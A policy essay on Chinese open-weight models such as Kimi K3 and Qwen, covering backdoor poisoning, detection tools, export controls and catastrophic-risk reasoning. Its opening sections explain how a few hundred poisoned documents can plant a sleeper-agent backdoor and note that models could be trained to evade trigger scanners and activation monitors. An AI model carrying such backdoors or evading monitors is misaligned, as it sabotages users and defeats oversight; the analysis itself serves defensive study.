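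For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anyone who can put a few hundred pages on the web might be able to supply that many documents, so a backdoor in a Chinese model could come from someone its developer had never heard of, including someone outside China.

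The result does not show that 250 web pages could make Kimi K3 sabotage code. The researchers chose a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because it is easy to measure. Inserting subtle flaws into code might take many more examples. K3 is also about 200 times as large as the biggest model they trained, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive a commercial model's post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

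### Looking for the trigger

Microsoft has built a scanner that searches a model's weights for backdoors and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It first prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. Poisoned models tend to respond with pieces of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests fragments of this text to find any that the model attends to almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and that make its output unusually predictable.

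*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that trigger a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

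Many triggers are imprecise, which makes scanning easier. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can also set it off. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during fine-tuning rarely responded to similar-looking triggers, and an attacker could deliberately train a model to ignore them.

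Another method looks for text close in meaning to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public copy of the "DEPLOYMENT" model. The method's top group of suspicious phrases included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would point an investigator toward the trigger.

A holder can also monitor the model for the behaviour itself. In controlled experiments, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity almost perfectly distinguished normal operation from a sleeper agent about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. This is promising for anyone who runs a model on their own machines, because they could run such a classifier continuously. But the researchers knew that these models had backdoors, and a developer could train a model to evade the classifier.

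Microsoft's scanner flags models with backdoors but does not repair them, so the main option is to discard a flagged model, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Specialised training has reduced backdoors in test models, even when the people doing it did not know the trigger. But without knowing the trigger, someone holding a copy of the model can't easily check whether the training worked.

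There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model, but that is only mildly reassuring. Microsoft tested its scanner on backdoors its own researchers had inserted in models of at most 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 200 times that size. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 covered its skills, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but not hidden triggers. However, a developer would take a considerable risk by planting a backdoor, because it cannot recall the published file and researchers with better tools could find the evidence years later.

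### One base model under many products

If a start-up builds a legal assistant on Qwen and an unrelated hospital uses the same Qwen model to summarise patients' notes, both products start with the base model's weaknesses. There is no particular reason to expect fine-tuning for legal work to remove a backdoor or make the model harder to hijack, so an attack that works on one product may also work on the other.

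This dependence is already common. Most of the new fine-tuned models that Meinhardt and colleagues counted in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate, from a blog post by the investment firm a16z, that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The figure leaves out start-ups that use only closed models, and it does not show how many rely on the same Chinese model. Even so, a flaw in a popular version of Qwen could affect many products.

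Closed models also create shared dependence, which is in some ways worse. If OpenAI's service fails or the company changes a model, it affects all its customers at once. Copies of Qwen on a thousand companies' servers keep running whatever happens to Alibaba. But a flaw in Qwen is harder to fix everywhere, because each company has to learn about it, find out whether its product is affected and install a fix. Some may not know which base model their supplier used.

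Fine-tuning gives some protection, because an attack designed for the original model may fail on a heavily altered version. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens, or documented a large failure across many products built on the same Chinese model. The risk follows from how companies reuse these models, but its size is unknown.

### How far inspection reaches

Supporters of open weights can reply, with good reason, that outsiders can look for all these problems, while customers of a closed model mostly have to trust its developer. Anyone with the weights can keep one version of a model and test it for as long as they like, without the developer seeing the questions or changing the model partway through. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2. Anyone with the weights can also look inside the model and retrain it.

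Researchers can already find some political traits this way. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing two models' internal features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular subject or behaviour. The researchers identified one feature each in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that they associated with alignment with the Chinese government. They then designed a test of how these features affected the models' answers to 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and press freedom in China.

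Finding a feature for censorship is easier than finding a backdoor, because researchers know what censorship looks like and can produce it by asking about Tiananmen Square. They can't reliably produce a backdoor's behaviour without knowing its trigger. A long search can find a hidden behaviour, but no current method can prove that a model of K3's size doesn't have one. Searching the training data for poisoned documents might help, but Moonshot has not published K3's.

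Only people who have a model's weights can inspect it this way. People who use K3 through a hosting company can test its answers but can't examine its internals or alter its weights. They have to rely on the host to do that, or on a laboratory such as CAISI that publishes its findings.

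## Can governments change how far the weights spread?

Governments can do a lot before a developer publishes a model's weights and very little afterwards. Beijing has the most direct power over Chinese releases because the developers are Chinese companies. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would cover the largest models, but the draft would let open releases through almost automatically. Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing, but it can slow the training of later models by restricting chips and limit what American companies do with published models.

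### From a court roundtable to ministry talks

At a May 2026 roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls. Technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or be open only within a strictly controlled group.

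Another scholar at the roundtable, Gu Lingyun, worried that nobody can recall published weights or see where they go. According to Cheung and Wang, some Chinese academics want to go further than Chen. Huang Li has called for a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the last condition would have barred the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and probably of most strong coding models.

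None of this was government policy. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* calls the tiers an unofficial proposal. But from June, the Ministry of Commerce had been leading closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, with the state planning agency taking part. The talks covered possible limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

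The talks were still continuing when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of July 21 that regulators were consulting chip companies as well as AI developers. Moonshot published K3's weights six days later. Around the same time, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the case for tiers to a general audience.

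### What the October draft would restrict

The talks resulted in Announcement No. 48 (2026), which China's Ministry of Commerce issued jointly with the science ministry on October 16. It contains a draft for public comment and a separate registration requirement that took effect the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. A company may not export a banned technology at all and needs a licence to export a restricted one. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), Rong (2026) sets out the tests for large models. The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of them:

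- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

The draft also restricts models trained on China's "important data", whatever their size, and bans the export of models trained on its "core data". Chinese law uses these terms for data that could affect national security or the economy, and treats core data as the more sensitive of the two.

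China's commerce ministry considers a restricted model exported when a company moves the technology itself from China to another country. The ministry's spokesperson applied this definition to several ways of doing business abroad in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) ("Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on the revised export catalogue").

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
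|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the rules |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the rules |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence or similar |
| Offers weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

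The spokesperson said an automatic licence would basically let a company export as soon as it had filed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") also distinguishes past releases, which the draft does not cover, from future ones, which can get automatic licences.

For open-weight models, the draft is closer to a duty to notify than to a ban. It is much less strict than Chen's second tier, which would have required a security assessment of every frontier release. But officials would still learn of releases in advance, and they could later end the automatic treatment without writing a new system of controls.

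Under the draft, Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but would get an automatic licence to publish the same weights for everyone, including the bank. Publication creates the greater risk of misuse, since the bank might keep its copy private. The ministry says this is to support open-source development and international cooperation, which suggests that the thresholds are meant more to keep valuable technology from particular foreign buyers than to keep dangerous models from the public.

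Some of the other entries are meant to prevent misuse. The draft bans exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The spokesperson warned that "non-state actors" could use such tools against critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses these entries alongside GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model that can build working attacks. If read broadly, the ban would stop the publication of almost any model as good at programming as GLM-5.3. The ministry probably has more specialised systems in mind, because it also says that most AI technology will remain free to export.

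### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 under the tests

With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 easily meets the parameter test, but it probably falls well short of the compute test. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

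DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is under the size limit. Rong places it in the global top ten, which would be enough to restrict it, but that ranking is now doubtful. V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring, and GLM-5.3, a newer and stronger model, was only eighth on Artificial Analysis's index in August. Indexes also rank models differently, so whether V4 Pro was restricted would depend largely on which one the ministry used.

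| Model | Parameters | In the global top ten? | Weights public before October 16? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Probably, at its launch | Yes | None on the published version |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes, according to Rong | Yes | None |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | Eighth on one index in August | Yes | None |
| Ernie 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Unclear | No | Licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers |
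| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Yes, on Artificial Analysis's index | No | Would have needed an automatic licence |

How K3 and V4 are classified has no practical effect, because anyone can already download them. But the public-domain exemption covers only what the developer published. Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.8-Max has image input and built-in tools that the downloadable version lacks, so the exemption doesn't cover those features. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 gets no exemption because its weights are closed.

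Size is a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 has about a ninth of K3's parameters but is better at building exploits, and it runs on cheaper hardware. A developer could also avoid the size test by training a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, but it would always cover ten models, even if the eleventh could do serious harm, and it would stop covering a model once enough better ones appeared. It would therefore do more to protect a lead than to stop any particular ability from spreading.

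### The registration duty

The thresholds are only a proposal, but since October 16 companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by October 16.

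The third case probably arose partly because of Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent became famous in 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. Rong sees the affair as an important reason for the new controls. It concerned a company leaving with its technology, which is a different problem from giving it away.

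The registration form fits private deals better than open releases. It has fields for the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value of the export. When Moonshot puts a model on Hugging Face, anyone in any country can download it, and most pay nothing. But an open licence authorises use abroad, so publication seems to fall under the second case.

Officials apparently read it that way. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions. As *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration can have mattered only for technology the company had not yet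 released.

The word "rights" suggests that registration involves permission, but the announcement mentions only a duty to supply information and leaves each company to judge whether its technology is on the list. If Yuyuan Tantian's wording is accurate, officials may already be using registration as a form of approval, before the licensing rules exist. Even so, they dealt with two companies in under a week, which is hardly enough time for a serious safety evaluation of a frontier model.

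Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, a week after the announcement, and published the weights in early November, roughly on the promised date. The registration duty did not visibly delay the release, though it isn't publicly clear whether Moonshot registered the model. K3.1 Pro would have met two of the three tests, so it is the best example so far of how Beijing treats a new frontier release under the temporary regime.

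The comment period closed on November 15, and Tencent published the weights of Hy4 five days later. The ministries seem not to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so companies still have to register, and the thresholds could change. Beijing could still require an ordinary licence for the largest open releases, for instance. So far, developers are publishing much as they did before.

### Why the American diffusion rule spared published weights

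The United States tried to control model weights before China did. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It limited exports of advanced chips and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in China's draft. It did not cover published weights.

Part of the reason was that US export regulations generally don't apply to information that is already public, on the view that controlling the export of something anyone can read is impractical. The Commerce Department also judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being, and noted that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

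The rule even exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one. There was little point in guarding a model's weights if people could download a better model. Each strong open release would therefore have raised the capability level at which the controls began, wherever the developer was based. By the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which only one American model beat on Artificial Analysis's index, the rule would have covered very few closed models.

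The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, and has not replaced it. Cheung and Wang report that the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei see a gap in the American system. In the scholars' view, a Chinese developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face has published them under US law, which makes them difficult to block.

A stricter rule would have made little difference, because export controls stop technology from leaving a country and K3 was developed outside the United States. The US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take a model down. That would inconvenience users, but Chinese developers also use ModelScope, which is based in China, and anyone with a copy can upload it to another site.

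### Bans and labels by country of origin

By July 2026 the debate in Washington had shifted to where the models came from. Cheung and Wang describe proposals to ban open-weight models based on their country of origin and to require labels stating that origin. Technology firms opposed the proposals in an open letter. The government had not imposed a ban by mid-October.

A ban would affect companies that obey it. NVIDIA would have to stop offering K3 to American customers, and banks and hospitals could not build products on Qwen. This would reduce their exposure to any flaws in those models. A ban would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminal groups would ignore it. Security firms that had found GLM-5.2 useful for investigating attacks would also have to give it up.

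A ban on Chinese models would be difficult to enforce even against law-abiding companies, because models can derive from one another in complicated ways. The ban should probably cover Perplexity's R1 1776, which has nearly the same weights as DeepSeek's R1. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a harder case because it has its own weights, and only some of its training answers came from Kimi K2.5.

Labels would raise the same questions and cost much less. A hospital could use a label to learn which base model its software uses, and so which security warnings to watch for. But labels would help only people who want this information, and would not reduce the number of copies or stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards.

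### The June order against two American models

The US government can quickly cut off access to a closed model. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under immediate export control. The order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside the country. Anthropic would need a separate licence for each transaction, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026) ("Weekly report on trade measures and legal services").

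Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers that evening, Americans included. It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Research laboratories, start-ups and large companies lost the service within hours. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access. Washington later lifted the order, and by mid-July Moonshot was using Fable 5 as a yardstick for K3. (The June date also weakens Moonshot's defence against the charge of copying Fable, since its employee Randy Xia counted only from July 1.)

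The episode shows that Washington has a legal tool for controlling closed models, which qualifies Cheung and Wang's statement that it has none for controlling model weights. The tool works because a single company runs every copy. If officials had learned on June 12 that Fable 5 could help someone build a weapon, they could have stopped almost all use of it that day, worked out what to do, and restored access once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

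Nobody could do this with K3. Moonshot could turn off its own service and ask hosting companies to do the same, and hosts that wanted its goodwill would probably agree. An attacker with a private copy might not hear about the request, and the two governments could not reliably find that copy even if they worked together.

The same order gave customers a good reason to prefer open weights. A foreign company that had built its business on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight because of a letter it could neither foresee nor appeal. A model running on the company's own servers would have kept working. There is no good evidence that the order drove customers to Chinese models, but it confirmed an argument that Chinese scholars and officials had been making for some time. If governments often cut off access to closed models, they will increase demand for open-weight ones.

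### What chip controls can still do

Export controls on chips mainly affect the development of the next model. K3's pre-training would have taken 8.7 million hours on one H100 chip, by the same rough estimate as before. A company with 10,000 H100s could finish in about 36 days, while one with 2,000 would need six months. The smaller company could also run far fewer experiments beforehand, which may matter more, because developers have to try many designs before they commit to one.

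Moonshot expects much longer gaps between its major releases if it loses all access to overseas computing. If the same happened to every Chinese developer, defenders would have more time between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one, unless a developer outside China released an open model with that ability sooner.

Better algorithms limit how long chip controls can delay a developer. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year, a developer with a sixth of its rival's chips could reach the rival's present level about a year later. The controls therefore have to be maintained to keep delaying it. Enforcement is also uneven. The Shenzhen bulletin reports that US officials had identified but not blacklisted dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted NVIDIA chips to universities.

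Chip controls can also limit how many copies of a published model people run. A chip shortage would constrain a Chinese organisation that wanted to use K3 on thousands of tasks at once. But running one copy takes only a server or two, and no plausible control would stop a determined buyer from getting those.

The US government restricts chip sales to China and some other countries, but most people and groups that hold the weights are not the targets of these controls. A criminal group in Europe or the United States can rent a suitable server by the hour. Governments could ask cloud companies to check who rents very large numbers of chips, which would help with large operations but would not stop someone from building an exploit in two days on one rented server.

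Tighter US controls may even encourage open release by giving small laboratories more reason to let other companies host their models. Chinese laboratories might then progress more slowly but publish a larger share of their work.

### Rules for companies and rules for releases

Some of these measures target particular actors, while others apply to anyone who carries out a certain activity. The main American tool of the first kind is the Entity List, an export blacklist. In 2025, a US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to it. The Commerce Department then held off, reportedly to avoid raising tension with Beijing. As of June 2026, it had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest pause in over a decade.

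Blacklisting DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software. It would not prohibit DeepSeek from publishing models or anyone from downloading them. It would affect open releases slowly and indirectly, by limiting the quality of later models. Governments would also have to keep updating the blacklist as new companies emerge. Few people outside China had heard of Moonshot when DeepSeek released R1, but eighteen months later Moonshot had the strongest open model.

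A rule about an activity avoids that problem because it covers any developer that crosses the threshold, including one nobody has noticed yet. But it has to cover the right activity. The diffusion rule covered the export of closed weights and exempted publication, so it could not affect open release.

| Measure | What it targets | Can it stop a Chinese model's first publication? | Can it affect copies already made? |
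|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Named companies | No, but it may slow the next model | No |
| US ban by country of origin | Chinese developers' models | No | Only copies held by people who obey it |
| Diffusion rule, withdrawn in 2025 | Export of the strongest closed weights | No | No |
| Chip controls | Chips, mostly those bound for China | No, but they may slow the next model | They limit large-scale use in places short of chips |
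| Announcement No. 48 | Export of technology above a threshold | Yes, if Beijing refuses a licence | No |

Only Beijing's draft applies directly to Chinese open releases, because it covers publication and the developers are within Beijing's jurisdiction. It could become an effective limit if officials made a small change and replaced the automatic licence with a real test of a model's hacking and biological capabilities. They could then delay a dangerous release, require the developer to weaken a capability first, or refuse permission. They would need a threshold based on those capabilities, since one based on model size would not have covered GLM-5.3.

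The draft exempts APIs, so Chinese developers could still sell access to a model they could not publish. A refusal to allow publication would therefore do less harm to the company, which perhaps makes it more likely. Beijing would have more to lose, because it has promised open technology to poorer countries and wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models.

A Chinese limit would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish. It would have a large effect at first, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but an American or European company could in time release something similar. Covering all developers would require matching rules in several countries. The United States and China could discuss a common threshold through the official AI dialogue they set up in September 2026, which includes a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has publicly proposed a threshold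 for open weights.

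## Does open release make the trainer's identity matter more or less for catastrophic risk?

Open release makes the trainer's identity matter less for how people use a model and more for which capabilities they can get. Moonshot AI can't control what a criminal group does with a copy of Kimi K3, but Moonshot alone decided to make the model available to everyone, including that group. How much that decision mattered depends mostly on how soon another trainer would have released a similar model.

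A trainer's identity covers whatever sets it apart from other trainers, including its skill, motives, security, testing and release policy as well as its nationality.

### Three places where a catastrophe could start

The three parts below are a convenient way to divide this risk for this question. There is no standard division, and a real catastrophe could involve more than one part.

| Part of the risk | What could go wrong | What depends on the trainer |
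|---|---|---|
| Inside the trainer, before release | Staff misuse a model, a thief steals it, or it does harm during testing | Almost everything |
| In every copy | The model has a dangerous skill, a backdoor or a habit of deception | What the model starts with, though holders can change some of it |
| Among holders | Someone uses a copy to attack others | Which model they have and how many of them can run it, but not their aims |

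*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mainly to IM1, a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. How OpenAI ran its tests therefore mattered far more than what it published. Open developers carry the same kind of risk, because they also have sole access to each model until they release it.

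### Why the trainer might matter less

The argument that open release makes the trainer's identity matter less for catastrophic risk has three premises: anyone can get a copy of the model, users' aims determine how they use it, and a rival's similar release soon makes one trainer's restraint pointless.

A group planning an attack could download K3 without Moonshot's approval, and the same file would be just as useful to the group whether the company that published it was responsible or reckless. But many people who can download a model can't run it, and the trainer influences how many can through the sizes it releases. DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1, and the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, as Commey notes. K3 needs a server that rents for about $75 an hour. As hardware gets cheaper, the trainer has less influence over who can run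 a model.

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a model's weights has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* holders does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is 0.005 per cent for five holders and about 9.5 per cent for 10,000. This result depends on the number of holders and what they are likely to do, whoever trained the model.

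The total changes a lot under different assumptions, which are also invented:

| Assumption | Yearly chance with 10,000 holders |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.5% |
| Defences stop nine attacks in ten | 1.0% |
| Only 1,000 of the holders have enough hardware for an attack | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 0.1% |
| The danger is concentrated in one year in ten, when each holder's chance is 1 in 10,000 | 6.3% on average |

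The last row shows the effect of correlation between holders' chances, which may rise together, for instance when somebody posts a method that works. The average falls because several successful attacks would happen in the same year, but in a year when the chances rise, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

Catastrophic risk depends on more than the aims of the people who hold a model, because someone who wants to cause a catastrophe also needs a model that can help. If a trainer left out a dangerous skill and so cut each holder's chance of success to a tenth, the effect would be the same as stopping nine attacks in ten. The idea that only the holders' aims matter is most plausible for skills that any good general model will have, such as programming.

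A second invented example supports the premise about rivals. Suppose six trainers each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. Cutting one trainer's chance to zero lowers this total only to 41 per cent, while halving the chance for all six lowers it to 26 per cent.

Real trainers do not decide independently. If all six relied on the same evidence and always reached the same decision, the total would be 10 per cent, not 47. Competition can raise the risk, because one release makes the next more likely. American laboratories responded to R1 partly by publishing open-weight models, according to Taboga, and Alibaba opened its largest model after Moonshot promised to publish K3. A trainer that withholds its weights may reduce the risk by more than six points, because its rivals are then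 under somewhat less pressure to release theirs.

A model that any careful trainer would consider dangerous may still do little harm if defenders have already fixed the flaws it can exploit, or if few people have the hardware to run it.

### Whom does restraint delay?

A rival's release usually comes later, and the wait affects some people more than others. Commey models this by giving each group a rate λ at which its members find a substitute for a model its trainer withholds, which they might do by stealing one, distilling one or downloading a rival's. After *t* years, the share still without a substitute is e^(−λt). This is also the share for whom an open release would have made a difference by then.

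Commey's example assumes that skilled attackers get a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and that defenders, who have fewer ways of getting one, do so at a rate of 0.70. After one year, 39 per cent of the skilled attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute. Casual attackers, who would use a dangerous model only if it were easy to get, have a rate close to zero, so nearly all of them would still have none. Withholding the model would therefore hold back casual attackers most, but it would also hold back a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

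The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. But a rival's open release would end the wait on the same day for every group with the hardware. Such releases have become common, with Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all publishing strong models between late July and the end of August 2026.

Similar models can still differ in how well they build exploits. GLM-5.3 was better at this than K3, which was already public, and K3.1 Pro, which followed in early November, may be better still. If so, withholding GLM-5.3 would have kept that level of skill out of public hands for about two months. That delay would have been a real benefit, but a small one compared with the company's loss of its most prominent release of the year.

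### Why the trainer might matter more

The opposite argument is that the trainer's identity matters more, because the trainer alone makes the irreversible choice to release the weights for everyone, its tests and data filtering affect every copy, and it keeps models that nobody else has.

In the invented example with 10,000 holders, each holder adds about 0.001 percentage points to the yearly risk. The trainer's decision to publish adds about 9.5 points because it creates almost all the holders at once, and the trainer can't undo it if problems appear in the first month. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* therefore puts great weight on what developers do before release.

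The main objection is that this attributes the whole risk to one trainer. If a rival would have published an equivalent model two months later, the decision to release brought the danger forward by two months, which adds about 1.7 points instead of 9.5. The trainer also may not be the only one deciding, since Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing. But some company still has to release first, and the one with the most capable model can't cite an existing equivalent.

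Trainers with similar models have taken very different precautions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, according to the *Taxonomy*. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI studied a version it had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

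Testing protects people only if the trainer is willing to act on the result. OpenAI compared its model with those already available, a baseline that the Centre for Future Generations calls a moving target. Small increases in danger from one release to the next can still add up.

People who have the weights can also undo much of what a trainer does, though removing refusals is easier than reversing data filtering. Even removable safeguards may help, because casual attackers might not bother to remove them. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6 per cent of them, giving selected defenders the model first in 31.3 per cent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the assumption sets tested, not probabilities that each policy is best.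 When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model closed did almost as well as open weights with safeguards.

A trainer also controls who gets access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a laboratory choosing between releasing a model to everyone and giving it to defenders first. Giving defenders a head start was the better choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations, depending on the model. It did best for Anthropic's move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the largest jump in attacking ability. But the calculation assumes that attackers stay one generation behind during the head start, and a rival's release could let them catch up. In one of Commey's examples, skilled attackers need three months on average to find a substitute, while defenders need two years to put their protection in place. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

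The premise about unreleased models applies more strongly to closed developers. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights within two weeks of launching it, so after launch it was the only holder of the model for just a short time, whereas OpenAI has kept IM1 to itself. Regular open release reduces a trainer's advantage over everyone else, so the trainer's identity matters less in this respect.

### The unilateralist's curse

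Even if every trainer cared only about the public good, one might well publish a model that the others rightly considered too dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group of agents who can each act alone, and who do so only if they expect the action to do more good than harm.

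Each agent estimates the action's true value, V*, with a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability 1 − F(−V*), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ. For example, if V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this probability is 16 per cent for one agent, about 50 per cent for four, and 82 per cent for ten. It rises even though no agent is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic one decides for the group.

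With open release, catastrophic risk depends largely on the least cautious trainer with a strong enough model, because perhaps ten to twenty organisations can train a near-frontier model and only one needs to publish its weights. The average caution of trainers is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They could share their evidence, follow a law or a majority vote, or demand a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. This would cut the chance of the harmful action in the example from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

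Scientists have shown this kind of restraint before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. National laws alone would not solve the problem for AI models, because the country that viewed a release most favourably could still allow it.

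*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the basic model assumes agents don't consider why nobody else has acted. A trainer's choice matters only if none of the others act, and their inaction is evidence that they see a problem. Suppose 15 agents each have a hunch about whether an action is beneficial, and each hunch is right 75 per cent of the time. If they all follow their hunches, at least one will take a harmful action 99 per cent of the time. In the more rational strategy, an agent with a favourable hunch acts only about 15 per cent of the time. By the same formulas, this cuts the chance that someone takes a harmful action to about 43 per cent, but the group also misses a beneficial one 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

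Others doubt that unilateral action is a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who did great good against the wishes of those around them, and argues that society already discourages dissent enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may support the mavericks, though people may remember the successes better than the failures.

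This is a good argument for tolerating unusual ideas, but a weaker one for publishing something irreversible with a small chance of an enormous loss. Armstrong (2016) makes roughly the right distinction in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He argues that institutions often keep individual mistakes in check. For example, a researcher can recommend a promising but possibly unsafe drug for further testing because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he considered future AI an example of all three.

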